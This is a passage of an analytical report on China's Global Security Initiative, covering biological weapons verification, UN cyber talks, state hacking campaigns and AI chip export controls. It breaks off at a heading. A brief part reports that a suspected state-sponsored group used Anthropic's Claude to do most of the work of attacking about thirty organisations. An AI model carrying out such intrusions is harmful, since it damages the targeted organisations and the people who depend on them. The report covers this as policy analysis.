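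China's record on chemical weapons is the best evidence that it is serious about wanting inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 OPCW inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. According to the white paper, the total is higher than any other member's. This is partly because China has a large chemical industry, and some inspections concern weapons that Japan abandoned there in the Second World War. Still, China has let foreign inspectors into its factories hundreds of times, so it knows what inspections involve.

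### The working group in 2026

The 2022 review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of seven topics. The group had 60 working days over four years and decides by consensus. Its members have colour-coded a draft report to mark what they have agreed. About 60 per cent of the draft had formal or informal agreement at the start of the February 2026 session, and 93.5 per cent by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). None of the agreed text is binding until the group adopts the whole report. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference is in 2027.

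Even if the current group succeeded completely, it would not produce a protocol. Its members agree that the 2027 conference should create another group, open to all parties, to work on compliance and verification. They also plan two standing mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. In February they disagreed about whether all verification measures must be legally binding, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". The United States also wanted verification to cover only the ban on having biological weapons and the duty to destroy them. Others wanted to include the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes, which China promotes through its own UN resolution.

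Guthrie names Iran and Russia, not China, as the delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. China's most visible stand in August was over the wording on the Tianjin Guidelines. The United States proposed deleting the sentence on them, although its State Department had supported the project that wrote them. Iran suggested that the group "take note" of the Guidelines. China pointed out that an earlier draft had used "endorse" and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Security concerns don't readily explain the American position or China's effort over the choice of verb, which suggests that both countries now identify the Guidelines with China.

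China has been gentler with Russia. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that Russian procedural objections reduced the December 2025 annual meeting to a single day of formalities, the third year in a row that Russia had raised them. In its history of the convention, China's Foreign Ministry lists the 2023 to 2025 annual meetings among those that "focused on key issues" such as verification. It also praises a 2021 joint statement with Russia on strengthening the convention. If China put verification first, it would have good reason to complain about Russia's tactics.

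Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

### Why China asks for less on AI

The white paper treats biological weapons and military AI very differently.

| | Biological weapons | Military AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing ban | The BWC | None |
| New rules | A legally binding protocol | A governance framework based on broad consensus |
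| International checks | A verification mechanism | Not proposed |
| New institution | A dedicated global agency | An inclusive international mechanism |

Even for the treaty on autonomous weapons that China says it would eventually accept, it has not asked for inspectors.

This is partly because states agreed long ago to ban biological weapons by treaty, so a protocol would only check whether they comply. But they haven't agreed on what to forbid in military AI.

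China also risks less from biological weapons inspections than from inspections of its military AI. It says it has no biological weapons, and if that is true, inspections would cause some inconvenience and perhaps expose some trade secrets. Its army is investing heavily in AI, and to confirm human control over command software, inspectors would have to see how Chinese officers make decisions in war.

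Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation. Bacteria, like software, are easy to copy and hide, yet China asks for verification of the BWC despite the experts' doubts.

A more cynical reading is that American opposition has, since 2001, let China call for a protocol and please the many developing countries that want one, while expecting never to receive an inspector. China's acceptance of chemical inspections is evidence against this reading, but the United States supported the chemical treaty, and China has not had to make the same choice about biology. The existing ban and the small military sacrifice involved are probably enough to explain why China asks for more here than on AI, but they don't show whether it would accept a protocol if one were on offer.

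### Accusations about laboratories

The United States and China each suspect the other's laboratories. In its annual reports on arms control compliance, the US State Department has said that research at Chinese military medical institutions, including work on toxins, raises concerns about China's compliance with the BWC. The department also says it cannot tell whether China eliminated the biological weapons programme it believes China had during the Cold War. China denies ever having had one. The reports rest largely on secret intelligence, and the public versions describe worrying research without showing that it had a hostile purpose.

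Chinese officials have demanded since 2020 that the United States open Fort Detrick, an army biodefence centre in Maryland, and account for the laboratories it funds abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they repeated Russian claims about American military biological work there. The United States had openly funded Ukrainian public health laboratories for years under a programme to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and Fluegel calls the Russian campaign disinformation. In November 2022, six months after Xi announced the GSI, Russia asked the Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

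The most bitter dispute is over the origin of Covid-19. The WHO sent an international team to Wuhan in early 2021, and the team and Chinese scientists judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. The WHO's director-general wanted the possibility studied further, but in July China rejected his plan for a second phase of the investigation, which included audits of Wuhan laboratories. The South China Morning Post noted that China promoted the Tianjin Guidelines in Geneva that year, during the dispute. In April 2025, China published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have started in the United States. That June, a WHO advisory group reported that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the data it had requested.

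Under the GSI, all of these fears could count as legitimate security concerns, to be resolved through dialogue. In 2022 Russia used the BWC's procedure for such dialogue to bring its charges about Ukraine to a formal meeting of the parties, which ended without agreement. The meeting could not settle whether the charges were true because nobody had the authority to check them, which is a strong argument for the protocol that China wants.

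China's conduct over Covid-19 weakens that argument. China demanded access to American laboratories while refusing to let outsiders examine its own a second time. It could fairly reply that tracing an outbreak is different from verifying a treaty, and that the WHO's plan singled out Wuhan while a protocol would also apply to Fort Detrick. But common security still depends on each state giving others some way to check its reassurances.

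### AI and biological risk

AI could add to the danger in two ways. A chatbot can help someone with limited training find a method and work out why an experiment failed, and specialised models can propose new genetic sequences for a skilled laboratory to build. When the working group met in August 2026, its chair cited recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new BWC measures have to cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

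Chinese policy recognises the problem unevenly. In *Remarks at the Opening Ceremony of the Second Regional Workshop* (2025), delivered in Guangzhou on 18 November, a Foreign Ministry official said that the convergence of AI and biotechnology was bringing new security risks as well as benefits. The official offered the GSI as a guide and complained that rules were lagging behind technology, but proposed no measure aimed at AI. The white paper published nine days later warns that people may misuse new biotechnologies but doesn't name AI in that context, although its chapter on chemical weapons does, and mentions a workshop that China held with the OPCW on AI and chemical safety. Shen's speech in October had the same gap.

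China's civilian AI policy is more direct. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025, warns that AI could give extremists knowledge they need for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This matters for priority 14 because a voluntary code for scientists does little about non-scientists who use AI to make up for their lack of expertise. The Tianjin Guidelines call for measures against the misuse of biological data and expertise, which could apply to an AI model trained on virus genomes, but they address scientists and scientific institutions, not the companies that build such models.

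On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the proposal to Covid-19 and blamed the pandemic on reckless experiments (The Washington Times, 2025), which gave China little reason to welcome it. He also gave few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist on the convention, notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and finds little substance in what he said.

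AI could plausibly help detect a hidden programme by searching scientific papers, purchases and other open information. For example, a search might show that a small institute had bought a large fermenter and stopped publishing. That would be a useful lead, but the institute might be developing a vaccine it hoped to patent, so somebody would still have to visit. Fluegel reports that no BWC expert expects AI to fill the gap alone. He values Trump's speech mainly as a political opening after decades of American resistance.

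Russia called the proposal "brilliant", but China was much more guarded. The day after Trump's speech, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry's spokesman about it, though not about biological weapons in particular. The spokesman defended the UN and did not mention the proposal, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 24, 2025*. In October, Shen told the First Committee that China "welcomes concrete proposals from all sides" on verification. He did not mention the United States or AI in that context.

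Chinese officials had reasons for caution. The proposal was vague, and many aspects were still unresolved when the United States held an event on it in Geneva in December 2025, although a senior State Department official attended. It was also unclear whose AI would do the verifying, and Fluegel's recommendation to sell the idea to Trump as a way to export American AI is unlikely to reassure Beijing. By August 2026 American diplomats were questioning whether verification should be legally binding, so China had not been offered the protocol it asks for. But Shen's general welcome committed China to nothing, and a government that has wanted verification since the 1990s could have proposed its own terms, such as shared control of the software and inspectors to follow up on its findings.

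## Cyberspace: sovereignty, state attacks and UN rules

Priority 13 of the GSI concept paper asks governments to cooperate on information security and to write global rules for digital governance. It builds on the Global Initiative on Data Security, which Wang Yi announced in September 2020, when the United States was urging other governments to keep Chinese companies out of their phone networks. The 2020 initiative, which is not binding, asks states not to damage or steal important data from one another's critical infrastructure, run mass surveillance against other states, or take data stored abroad without the host government's permission. It also asks companies to obey local law and not to leave back doors (hidden ways in) in their products.

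China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also cites two regional texts on data security, one with the League of Arab States (March 2021) and one with five Central Asian countries (June 2022). Only the second came after the GSI, by two months.

### Sovereignty and alliances

The November 2025 white paper applies the GSI's principle of respect for sovereignty to cyberspace, under the name "cyber sovereignty". According to China's State Council Information Office, a state has jurisdiction over the networks, data and online activity in its territory, and may protect them against attack and theft. Few governments would object to that, but the office adds that no state may use digital technology to spread disinformation, promote "peaceful evolution" (the Party's term for a gradual, foreign-inspired shift to liberal democracy) or stir up "color revolutions". Western governments mostly use "cybersecurity"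 to mean protecting machines and data. The Chinese concept also covers what people read, so a foreign news site can count as a security threat, just as a virus can.

China extended the idea in July 2026, when *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) presented "digital sovereignty" as a new principle. Under this principle, each country may choose its own AI technologies, products and services, and nobody may force it to take sides. This applies the GSI's case against blocs to buying software. It would protect a government from American pressure if it wants Chinese AI, and equally from Chinese pressure if it wants American AI.

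The white paper also rejects military alliances in cyberspace and the deployment of cyber forces in the Asia-Pacific. This is probably aimed at the American practice of sending military teams to partner countries, at their invitation, to search government networks for intruders. The GSI's general argument against alliances implies that such a team makes its host safer at China's expense, though the host could answer that the team harms only the intruder. Meanwhile, China's PLA created a separate Cyberspace Force in April 2024, and the white paper refers to deterring cyber conflicts and strengthening China's "cyber counterbalance ability".

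Paraguay's case shows how Beijing treats a small state that complains. When the United States and Paraguay spoke of a hacking threat from China in July 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman urged "relevant countries" not to serve as geopolitical tools, according to Global Times' *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes* (2026). Paraguay is one of the few countries that still recognise Taiwan, which may explain some of the sharpness of the reply. Even so, the spokesman might have offered to look at the evidence, in line with the GSI's fourth commitment.

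### The law of armed conflict

The white paper says that China takes a "prudent approach" to applying the law of armed conflict in cyberspace. The phrase sounds harmless, but it marks the deepest legal disagreement in the UN's cyber talks. The argument goes like this:

1. Two bodies of law deal with war. The UN Charter governs when a state may use force. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how everyone must fight once a war has begun, whoever started it.
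2. China accepts that the Charter's principles apply in cyberspace. Its 2021 legal position, which a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia reproduces in CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* (2021), nevertheless asks for "prudence" both on humanitarian law and on the rules about resorting to force.
3. The reason China gives is that states must not turn cyberspace into a new battlefield. Cuba spelled out the fear at the UN in July 2026: if the law of war applies automatically, governments will treat a cyberattack as an armed attack and claim the right to shoot back.
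4. Most of the other governments that addressed the point think this confuses the two bodies of law. Whether a cyberattack justifies self-defence is a question about the Charter. Humanitarian law doesn't answer it and gives nobody permission to attack.

The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the July debate. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states including Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Mexico and much of Europe, argued that failing to apply humanitarian law leaves civilians less protected. Brazil gave the sharpest reply to the battlefield argument, saying that if accepting limits on cyber operations legitimised cyberwar, then the existence of humanitarian law would legitimise war in general.

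In a war between two countries, one side's army might run its supply software in a commercial data centre that also holds a hospital's patient records. The enemy's hackers could wipe the whole centre in a minute, or spend a week finding a way to disable only the army's software. Humanitarian law requires them to attack only military targets, take precautions, weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and respect medical services. The UN Charter bans starting the war but doesn't regulate what the hackers may do once it has begun. Without humanitarian law, the hospital would have to rely on human rights law, whose reach into another country's territory is disputed, or on the hackers' goodwill.

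China's case for caution is stronger than the battlefield argument suggests. Its delegate said in July that cyber conflicts make it hard to tell peace from war and civilians from combatants, and that big technology companies make this harder by taking part in wars. One question is whether engineers at a data centre who repair an army's software under fire are still civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees in *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) that important questions are open, especially about attacks that destroy data without physical damage. Israel accepts that the law applies but warns against carrying over rules made for physical battlefields without examining each one.

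These are reasons to work out the details, and Switzerland's group has proposed a list of topics for doing so, but they are weak reasons to doubt that humanitarian law applies at all. China's own argument seems to assume that it does, since its delegate asked whether the companies' conduct complies with "distinction and military necessity", which are principles of that law. In 2021 a Chinese expert also joined the consensus on a UN report which noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict.

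### Twenty-eight years at the UN

Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998. Small groups of government experts then drew up the framework for responsible state behaviour, which combines existing international law with eleven voluntary norms from 2015 and measures to build confidence and help poorer countries. One norm asks states not to deliberately damage one another's critical infrastructure. The white paper claims that the framework grew out of the code of conduct that China, Russia and others submitted in 2011 and revised in 2015. This gives the code too much credit, since the experts' 2015 report only noted it as a proposal.

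China has usually sided with Russia when it came to a vote.

| Year | Proposal | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Russia: a working group open to all states | For |
| 2018 | United States: another small expert group | Against |
| 2019 | Russia: talks on a cybercrime treaty | For |
| 2022 | France and others: a permanent programme to carry out the existing norms | Against |
| 2024 | The UN Convention against Cybercrime | Joined consensus |
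| 2025 | Resolution 80/16: a permanent Global Mechanism | Joined consensus |

States disagree over whether the UN should write new law or make existing rules work. China prefers new law and bodies where every state has a say. It voted against the American-backed expert group but then took part in it.

A second UN open-ended working group ran from 2021 to July 2025. Global Partners Digital (2025), a British organisation that follows these talks, calls international law arguably the group's most divisive issue and names Russia, Iran and their allies as the main opponents of going further on it. Explicit language on humanitarian law was dropped from the final report, which needed consensus. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* notes that states recognised risks from ransomware and AI without agreeing on concrete measures, and that proposals to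 oversee commercial spyware were also dropped.

Resolution 80/16 endorsed the report and with it the permanent Global Mechanism. The United States also joined the consensus, though it objected in its *Explanation of vote* to the report's references to gender and the UN's development goals. The Mechanism works by consensus and held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first meetings of the Mechanism's two thematic groups for 7 to 11 December.

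China used the July session to press for a new treaty, and called Russia's draft convention on information security "a very good basis for discussion". France replied that only a few states consider this a priority, and that the strongest supporters of a new treaty are violating existing law, a reference to Russia's actions in Ukraine. South Korea and Israel see no need for a new treaty. Kiribati, which sent three people, asked for patience because its officials first need time to learn existing law. Brazil took a middle position, arguing that states can apply existing law now and still add binding rules later. China's position would be stronger if it adopted this approach. By urging caution on existing rules while it waits for new ones, China leaves a gap that could last for years, since Russia's draft has little prospect of consensus.

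China also disputed the procedure. The chair, Ambassador Lopez, had appointed people to run the thematic groups and wanted to pick topics with broad support. At an earlier meeting that week, according to the United Nations transcript, China's delegate objected that this would turn consensus "into a certain kind of voting". He wanted states either to agree on the topics or to be free to raise their own. He said companies and campaigners could hold their discussions in another room, where interested governments could listen.

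A few days earlier, more than 30 organisations and experts had protested in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) that the number of objections to outside participants was unprecedented. Italy said that Russia had objected to four of these participants. China did not say in its speech whether it had blocked anyone. Its defence of consensus matches what it says elsewhere about the UN. But private companies own most of the networks under discussion and find many of the intrusions, so keeping them out leaves diplomats less informed.

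The cybercrime convention is the only binding result so far. China supported the talks from the start, tried unsuccessfully to make spreading false information a crime under the treaty, and signed the text in Hanoi in October 2025. The treaty requires its parties to outlaw hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse material, and to share electronic evidence of serious crimes. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the evidence rules to pursue critics abroad. The treaty deals with criminals, however, and does little about a state's own hackers. Kiribati spent three years on the negotiations, and its delegate said its networks were "not one day better defended" at the end.

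### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the United States and four close allies disclosed Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that they attribute to the Chinese state. In February 2024, the agencies reported that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The hackers used stolen passwords and the victims' own administrative tools rather than malicious software, so their activity looked like that of ordinary staff. At one organisation, they reached files with connection details for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

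The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They inferred this mainly from the targets, since a small water company has little information worth years of effort to steal. The security firm Dragos later described one victim, a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the intruders stayed for more than 300 days and collected data on how its electricity grid works. The public evidence for the intrusions is good, but the public evidence that Beijing ordered them is weaker because the agencies keep much of their intelligence secret.

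China called the first report disinformation. In April 2024 its national computer virus centre argued that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang, which American agencies had presented as a Chinese threat to win bigger budgets. The centre relied on internet addresses that it said the gang and Volt Typhoon had shared. This is weak evidence, because criminals and states often route attacks through the same hijacked equipment, and a gang seeking ransoms would have little reason to hide in a network for five years. Beijing has never publicly admitted to the intrusions, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked them to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission.

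Salt Typhoon, which became public in autumn 2024, looks like espionage. The intruders broke into telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and took records of who had called whom. They also listened to some calls by political figures and reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries published technical details and named three Chinese companies that they said supplied China's army and its Ministry of State Security. China denied this as well.

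The GSI's principle of indivisible security applies closely to Volt Typhoon. If China could cut off water and power in American towns, Washington might hesitate to defend Taiwan. China would be safer, and the people in those towns would be less safe without knowing it. China's more specific rules also cover the two cases. Each accusation in the table is assumed to be true, including one that China makes against the US National Security Agency (NSA).

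| China's rule | Volt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon | NSA and China's time centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mass surveillance of other states (2020) | No clear breach | Breach | No clear breach |
| No unauthorised entry into another state's networks (2021) | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| No sabotage of critical infrastructure (2026) | Prepared, not carried out | No breach | Prepared, not carried out |

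In 2021 China's Foreign Ministry wrote that unauthorised penetration of a network in another state may violate that state's sovereignty and so be a wrongful act under international law. This is stricter than some Western positions. Britain has held since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule that such intrusions can break, so on its view copying phone records from abroad may not violate international law. The case against Salt Typhoon is clearest under China's own standard.

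### China's accusations against the United States

The time centre in the last column is the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which sets the official time for China's banks, power grid and phone networks. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of stealing data from the phones of the centre's employees since 2022, and of later using 42 tools against the centre's network. Chinese authorities published technical findings, which the United States has neither confirmed nor refuted.

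Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian returned to the case on 27 August 2026, the day after the US Justice Department and the FBI announced the seizure of internet domains behind two hacking platforms, which they attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group called "QTFY". *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that Lin said the American statement lacked evidence and that the NSA had been "pre-positioning" itself to disrupt the time centre. According to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), he asked both countries, as "major cyber powers", to take the lead in observing international rules.

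The charge against the NSA is believable. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei, and American military doctrine since 2018 has called for operating inside adversaries' networks before a conflict. A Chinese general could reasonably conclude that China needs the same ability to deter the United States from using it.

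But that is an argument for deterrence, and the GSI was supposed to offer something better. The concept paper makes no exception for states that merely copy their rivals. Lin's complaint also helps clarify a point that the 2026 rule leaves vague. If lying in wait inside the time centre is dangerous before any damage is done, so is lying in wait inside a water company. Beijing and Washington accuse each other of doing this, and their language suggests that both think it is wrong.

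States could agree not to prepare to sabotage at least a short list of civilian targets, such as water systems and hospitals. In the July position paper, China proposed a general ban on sabotaging infrastructure, but it has not proposed a ban on preparing to do so. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since a foothold in a network may be no more than a stolen password.

### Attacks with AI

Chinese officials said much more about AI-enabled attacks in 2026 than the concept paper had. In July, China submitted a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper, *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), to the Global Mechanism. The paper warns that AI makes it easier to start cyberattacks and conflicts between countries. The ministry wants global standards for testing the risks of large AI models, and wants AI to be a "shield" for cybersecurity instead of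 a tool of hegemony. The paper doesn't say who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software weaknesses and write malicious code. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). His worry is reasonable, since a model that finds flaws quickly helps whoever has it first, and American companies decide who that is. Yet the first of the six AI risks Chen listed was the threat to political and ideological security from AI-generated rumours, rather than hacking, which again reflects China's broad idea of cybersecurity.

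In the autumn, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said China was "highly likely" to use AI routinely for hacking by 2028. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied on 4 November that Britain was making a speculative accusation without evidence (Yang, 2026, *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK*). According to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), she compared the accusation to pouring the "new wine" of suppressing Chinese AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks.

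Mao had a point that forecasts are speculative, but there was some evidence for this one. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude model to target about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work and succeeding in a few cases.

Mao also said that AI-enabled attacks are a problem for every country and need new rules made at the UN. In July, the Red Cross had asked governments to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber tools call for limits beyond existing law. Unlike Mao, it starts from humanitarian law and asks what to add. New rules for AI would still have to specify how an automated attack should treat a data centre that serves both an army and a hospital, and China has so far urged caution on questions of that kind.

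## Export controls and the claimed right to technology

China has both security and commercial objections to restrictions on technology sales. The security objection rests on the claim that security and development, one of the GSI's four pairs, are indivisible. China has raised this objection at the UN General Assembly four times since 2021, and Chinese officials now use it mainly against American limits on AI chips. China also restricts its own exports, especially of rare earths, metals used in the strongest magnets.

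### The argument

Chinese diplomats have spread the argument over several documents. Its main parts are in the concept paper and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), which the ministry wrote to win votes:

1. Development makes states safer, because it removes what the concept paper calls "the breeding ground for insecurity".
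2. Development needs technology. The ministry lists electronics, communications, aerospace, biology, chemistry and nuclear science as fields in which every country needs access.
3. A government that withholds technology therefore holds back another country's development and makes it less secure.
4. If it does this to make itself safer, it gains security at the other's expense, which the GSI's fourth commitment rules out.

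The first two steps are fairly safe, but the third is not. A country that cannot buy the best AI chips keeps the chips it has but misses out on faster growth. China can call this a harm only if sellers have some duty to supply the chips. Technology that speeds up a country's economic growth can also strengthen its army, which makes its neighbours less safe. Under indivisible security, the neighbours' fears count too, so a seller could answer that supplying the chips would make the buyer safer at the expense of the seller's own security.

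### The resolution on peaceful uses

China has tried to establish such a duty at the UN. In autumn 2021 it brought a draft resolution to the First Committee with 26 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The General Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 76/234, and priority 4 of the concept paper opens by calling for its full implementation.

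China's 2021 UN General Assembly resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, recognises an "inalienable right" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The wording comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where it concerns nuclear energy. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections, and in return they may share in civilian nuclear technology. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises. The resolution extends the right from these particular fields to anything with a peaceful use.

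That is a large step, because no treaty limits military AI, and a company that buys AI chips has not accepted inspections in exchange. The ministry's working paper addresses this objection by arguing that the right is not "a byproduct of fulfilling the non-proliferation obligations" but follows from every state's right to development. The UN General Assembly proclaimed a right to development in a non-binding declaration in 1986, and governments still disagree about who owes what to whom under it.

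The resolution's demands are much milder than its preamble. The Assembly urges states to promote cooperation and not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". A government that has never committed to selling AI chips can therefore comply without changing its export controls.

China revised the text for later sessions. The third version, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), is UN General Assembly resolution 79/80.

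| Point | 2021 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition on the right | "In accordance with relevant international obligations" | None in that paragraph |
| Who faces undue restrictions | Developing countries | Member states, especially developing ones |
| Unilateral coercive measures | Not mentioned | Singled out, where they violate international law |
| Groups that coordinate export controls | Open to all states, with no restrictions on what developing countries need for peaceful purposes | Inclusive, in line with their mandates, with no "undue" restrictions |
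| Next step | A report by the Secretary-General | More dialogue, possibly guiding principles |

The newer text is more useful to China in its own dispute with Washington, because any state can now complain, whether or not others regard it as developing. But it is also a concession by China, because the 2021 wording, read literally, would have stopped export control groups from refusing a developing country anything it wanted for a peaceful purpose.

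The UN General Assembly adopted the 2021 resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so fewer than half of the participating states supported it. The United States was among 55 countries that had voted against it in committee, as Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. China's State Council Information Office describes the Assembly's 2021 vote as "broad support" and the majorities in 2022 and 2024 as overwhelming.

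The Assembly adopted a fourth version in early December 2026. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun claimed another large majority, but Xinhua's report of his remarks included no figures. He said that the gap between North and South was widening as AI advanced, and that the vote showed how unpopular a "technology iron curtain" was. A month earlier, his colleague Mao Ning had called carrying out the resolution a priority of the GSI, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service.

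### Why others voted against it

Opponents feared that the resolution would weaken the groups through which exporting countries coordinate their controls. The four main groups are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological items) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional arms and dual-use goods). None is based on a treaty, and each chooses its own members. If membership were open to every country, as the Assembly wanted in 2021, the groups would have to admit the governments they were set up to keep supplies from. Syria, which co-sponsored the resolution with China that year, had lost its vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in April for using chemical weapons.

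China belongs to only one of the multilateral export control regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. This gives China an interest in moving discussion of export controls to the UN, where it has a vote, though its complaint may still be valid.

In the working paper, the ministry answers that the resolution only holds these groups to their own principles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, is not supposed to target any state or impede genuine civilian trade. The ministry accuses "a certain country" of wanting to rebuild CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc and China. This is the ministry's best point, because controls written against one country by name differ from controls on goods that nobody should sell to terrorists.

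The ministry also disputes two American statistics. Washington points out that its controls affect less than one per cent of global trade, and the ministry replies that this one per cent is cutting-edge technology. This is a good reply, because share of trade is a poor measure of a restriction aimed at the most valuable goods. Washington also says it refuses only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry replies that most of the refused applications come from developing countries, but gives no data. It does not mention that companies seldom apply for licences they expect to be refused.

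### American controls on AI chips

The same demand appears in China's December 2021 paper on military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that because AI is dual-use, states should regulate it but also "remove man-made barriers" in science and technology. American officials also start from AI's dual use, but conclude that selling AI hardware for civilian use inevitably helps an army too.

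In 2021 the main barriers were American blacklists of particular companies, such as Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed much stricter controls. It began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricted machines for making advanced chips, barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips, and applied the rules to many foreign products that depend on American technology. A year later it lowered the performance threshold for controlled chips, because the American chip designer Nvidia had made slightly weaker ones for the Chinese market.

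Policy under President Trump has been less consistent. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's newer chip for China. It allowed them again in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese magnets. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

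The latest rule, issued on 16 November 2026, tightens the controls again. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Chinese companies that could not legally buy leading chips could still rent time on them abroad. The Commerce Department now requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China have 90 days to obtain a licence, and officials will review applications case by case, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026).

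EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain kinds of access at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach the threshold, which is low compared with the tens of thousands of such chips that companies use to train leading models.

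China responded the next day. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far and of "long-arm jurisdiction". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the United States had departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that Trump was due in China that week and that his administration was divided over chip sales. The chips are also a bargaining point in the two governments' talks on AI risk.

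China's State Council Information Office had already attacked a "small yard with high fences" in its white paper of November 2025. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had used the phrase to promise strict controls on a small number of technologies. The white paper uses it for a "mentality" with which a handful of countries cut supply chains and restrict developing countries in the name of non-proliferation.

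US export controls began with a few chips and machines bound for China and now cover data centres in five countries that are not American adversaries. A Malaysian company that wants chips for Malaysian customers has to apply for a licence because other companies in Malaysia might pass their chips to China. China's argument about developing countries is strongest in cases like this, because it no longer depends on seeing China as the injured party.

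Washington's answer is that restricted chips do reach China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. That is enough power for very roughly a million H100s. The finding supports the American case for wider rules, but it also suggests that four years of controls have worked less well than US officials hoped.

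### The case for the controls

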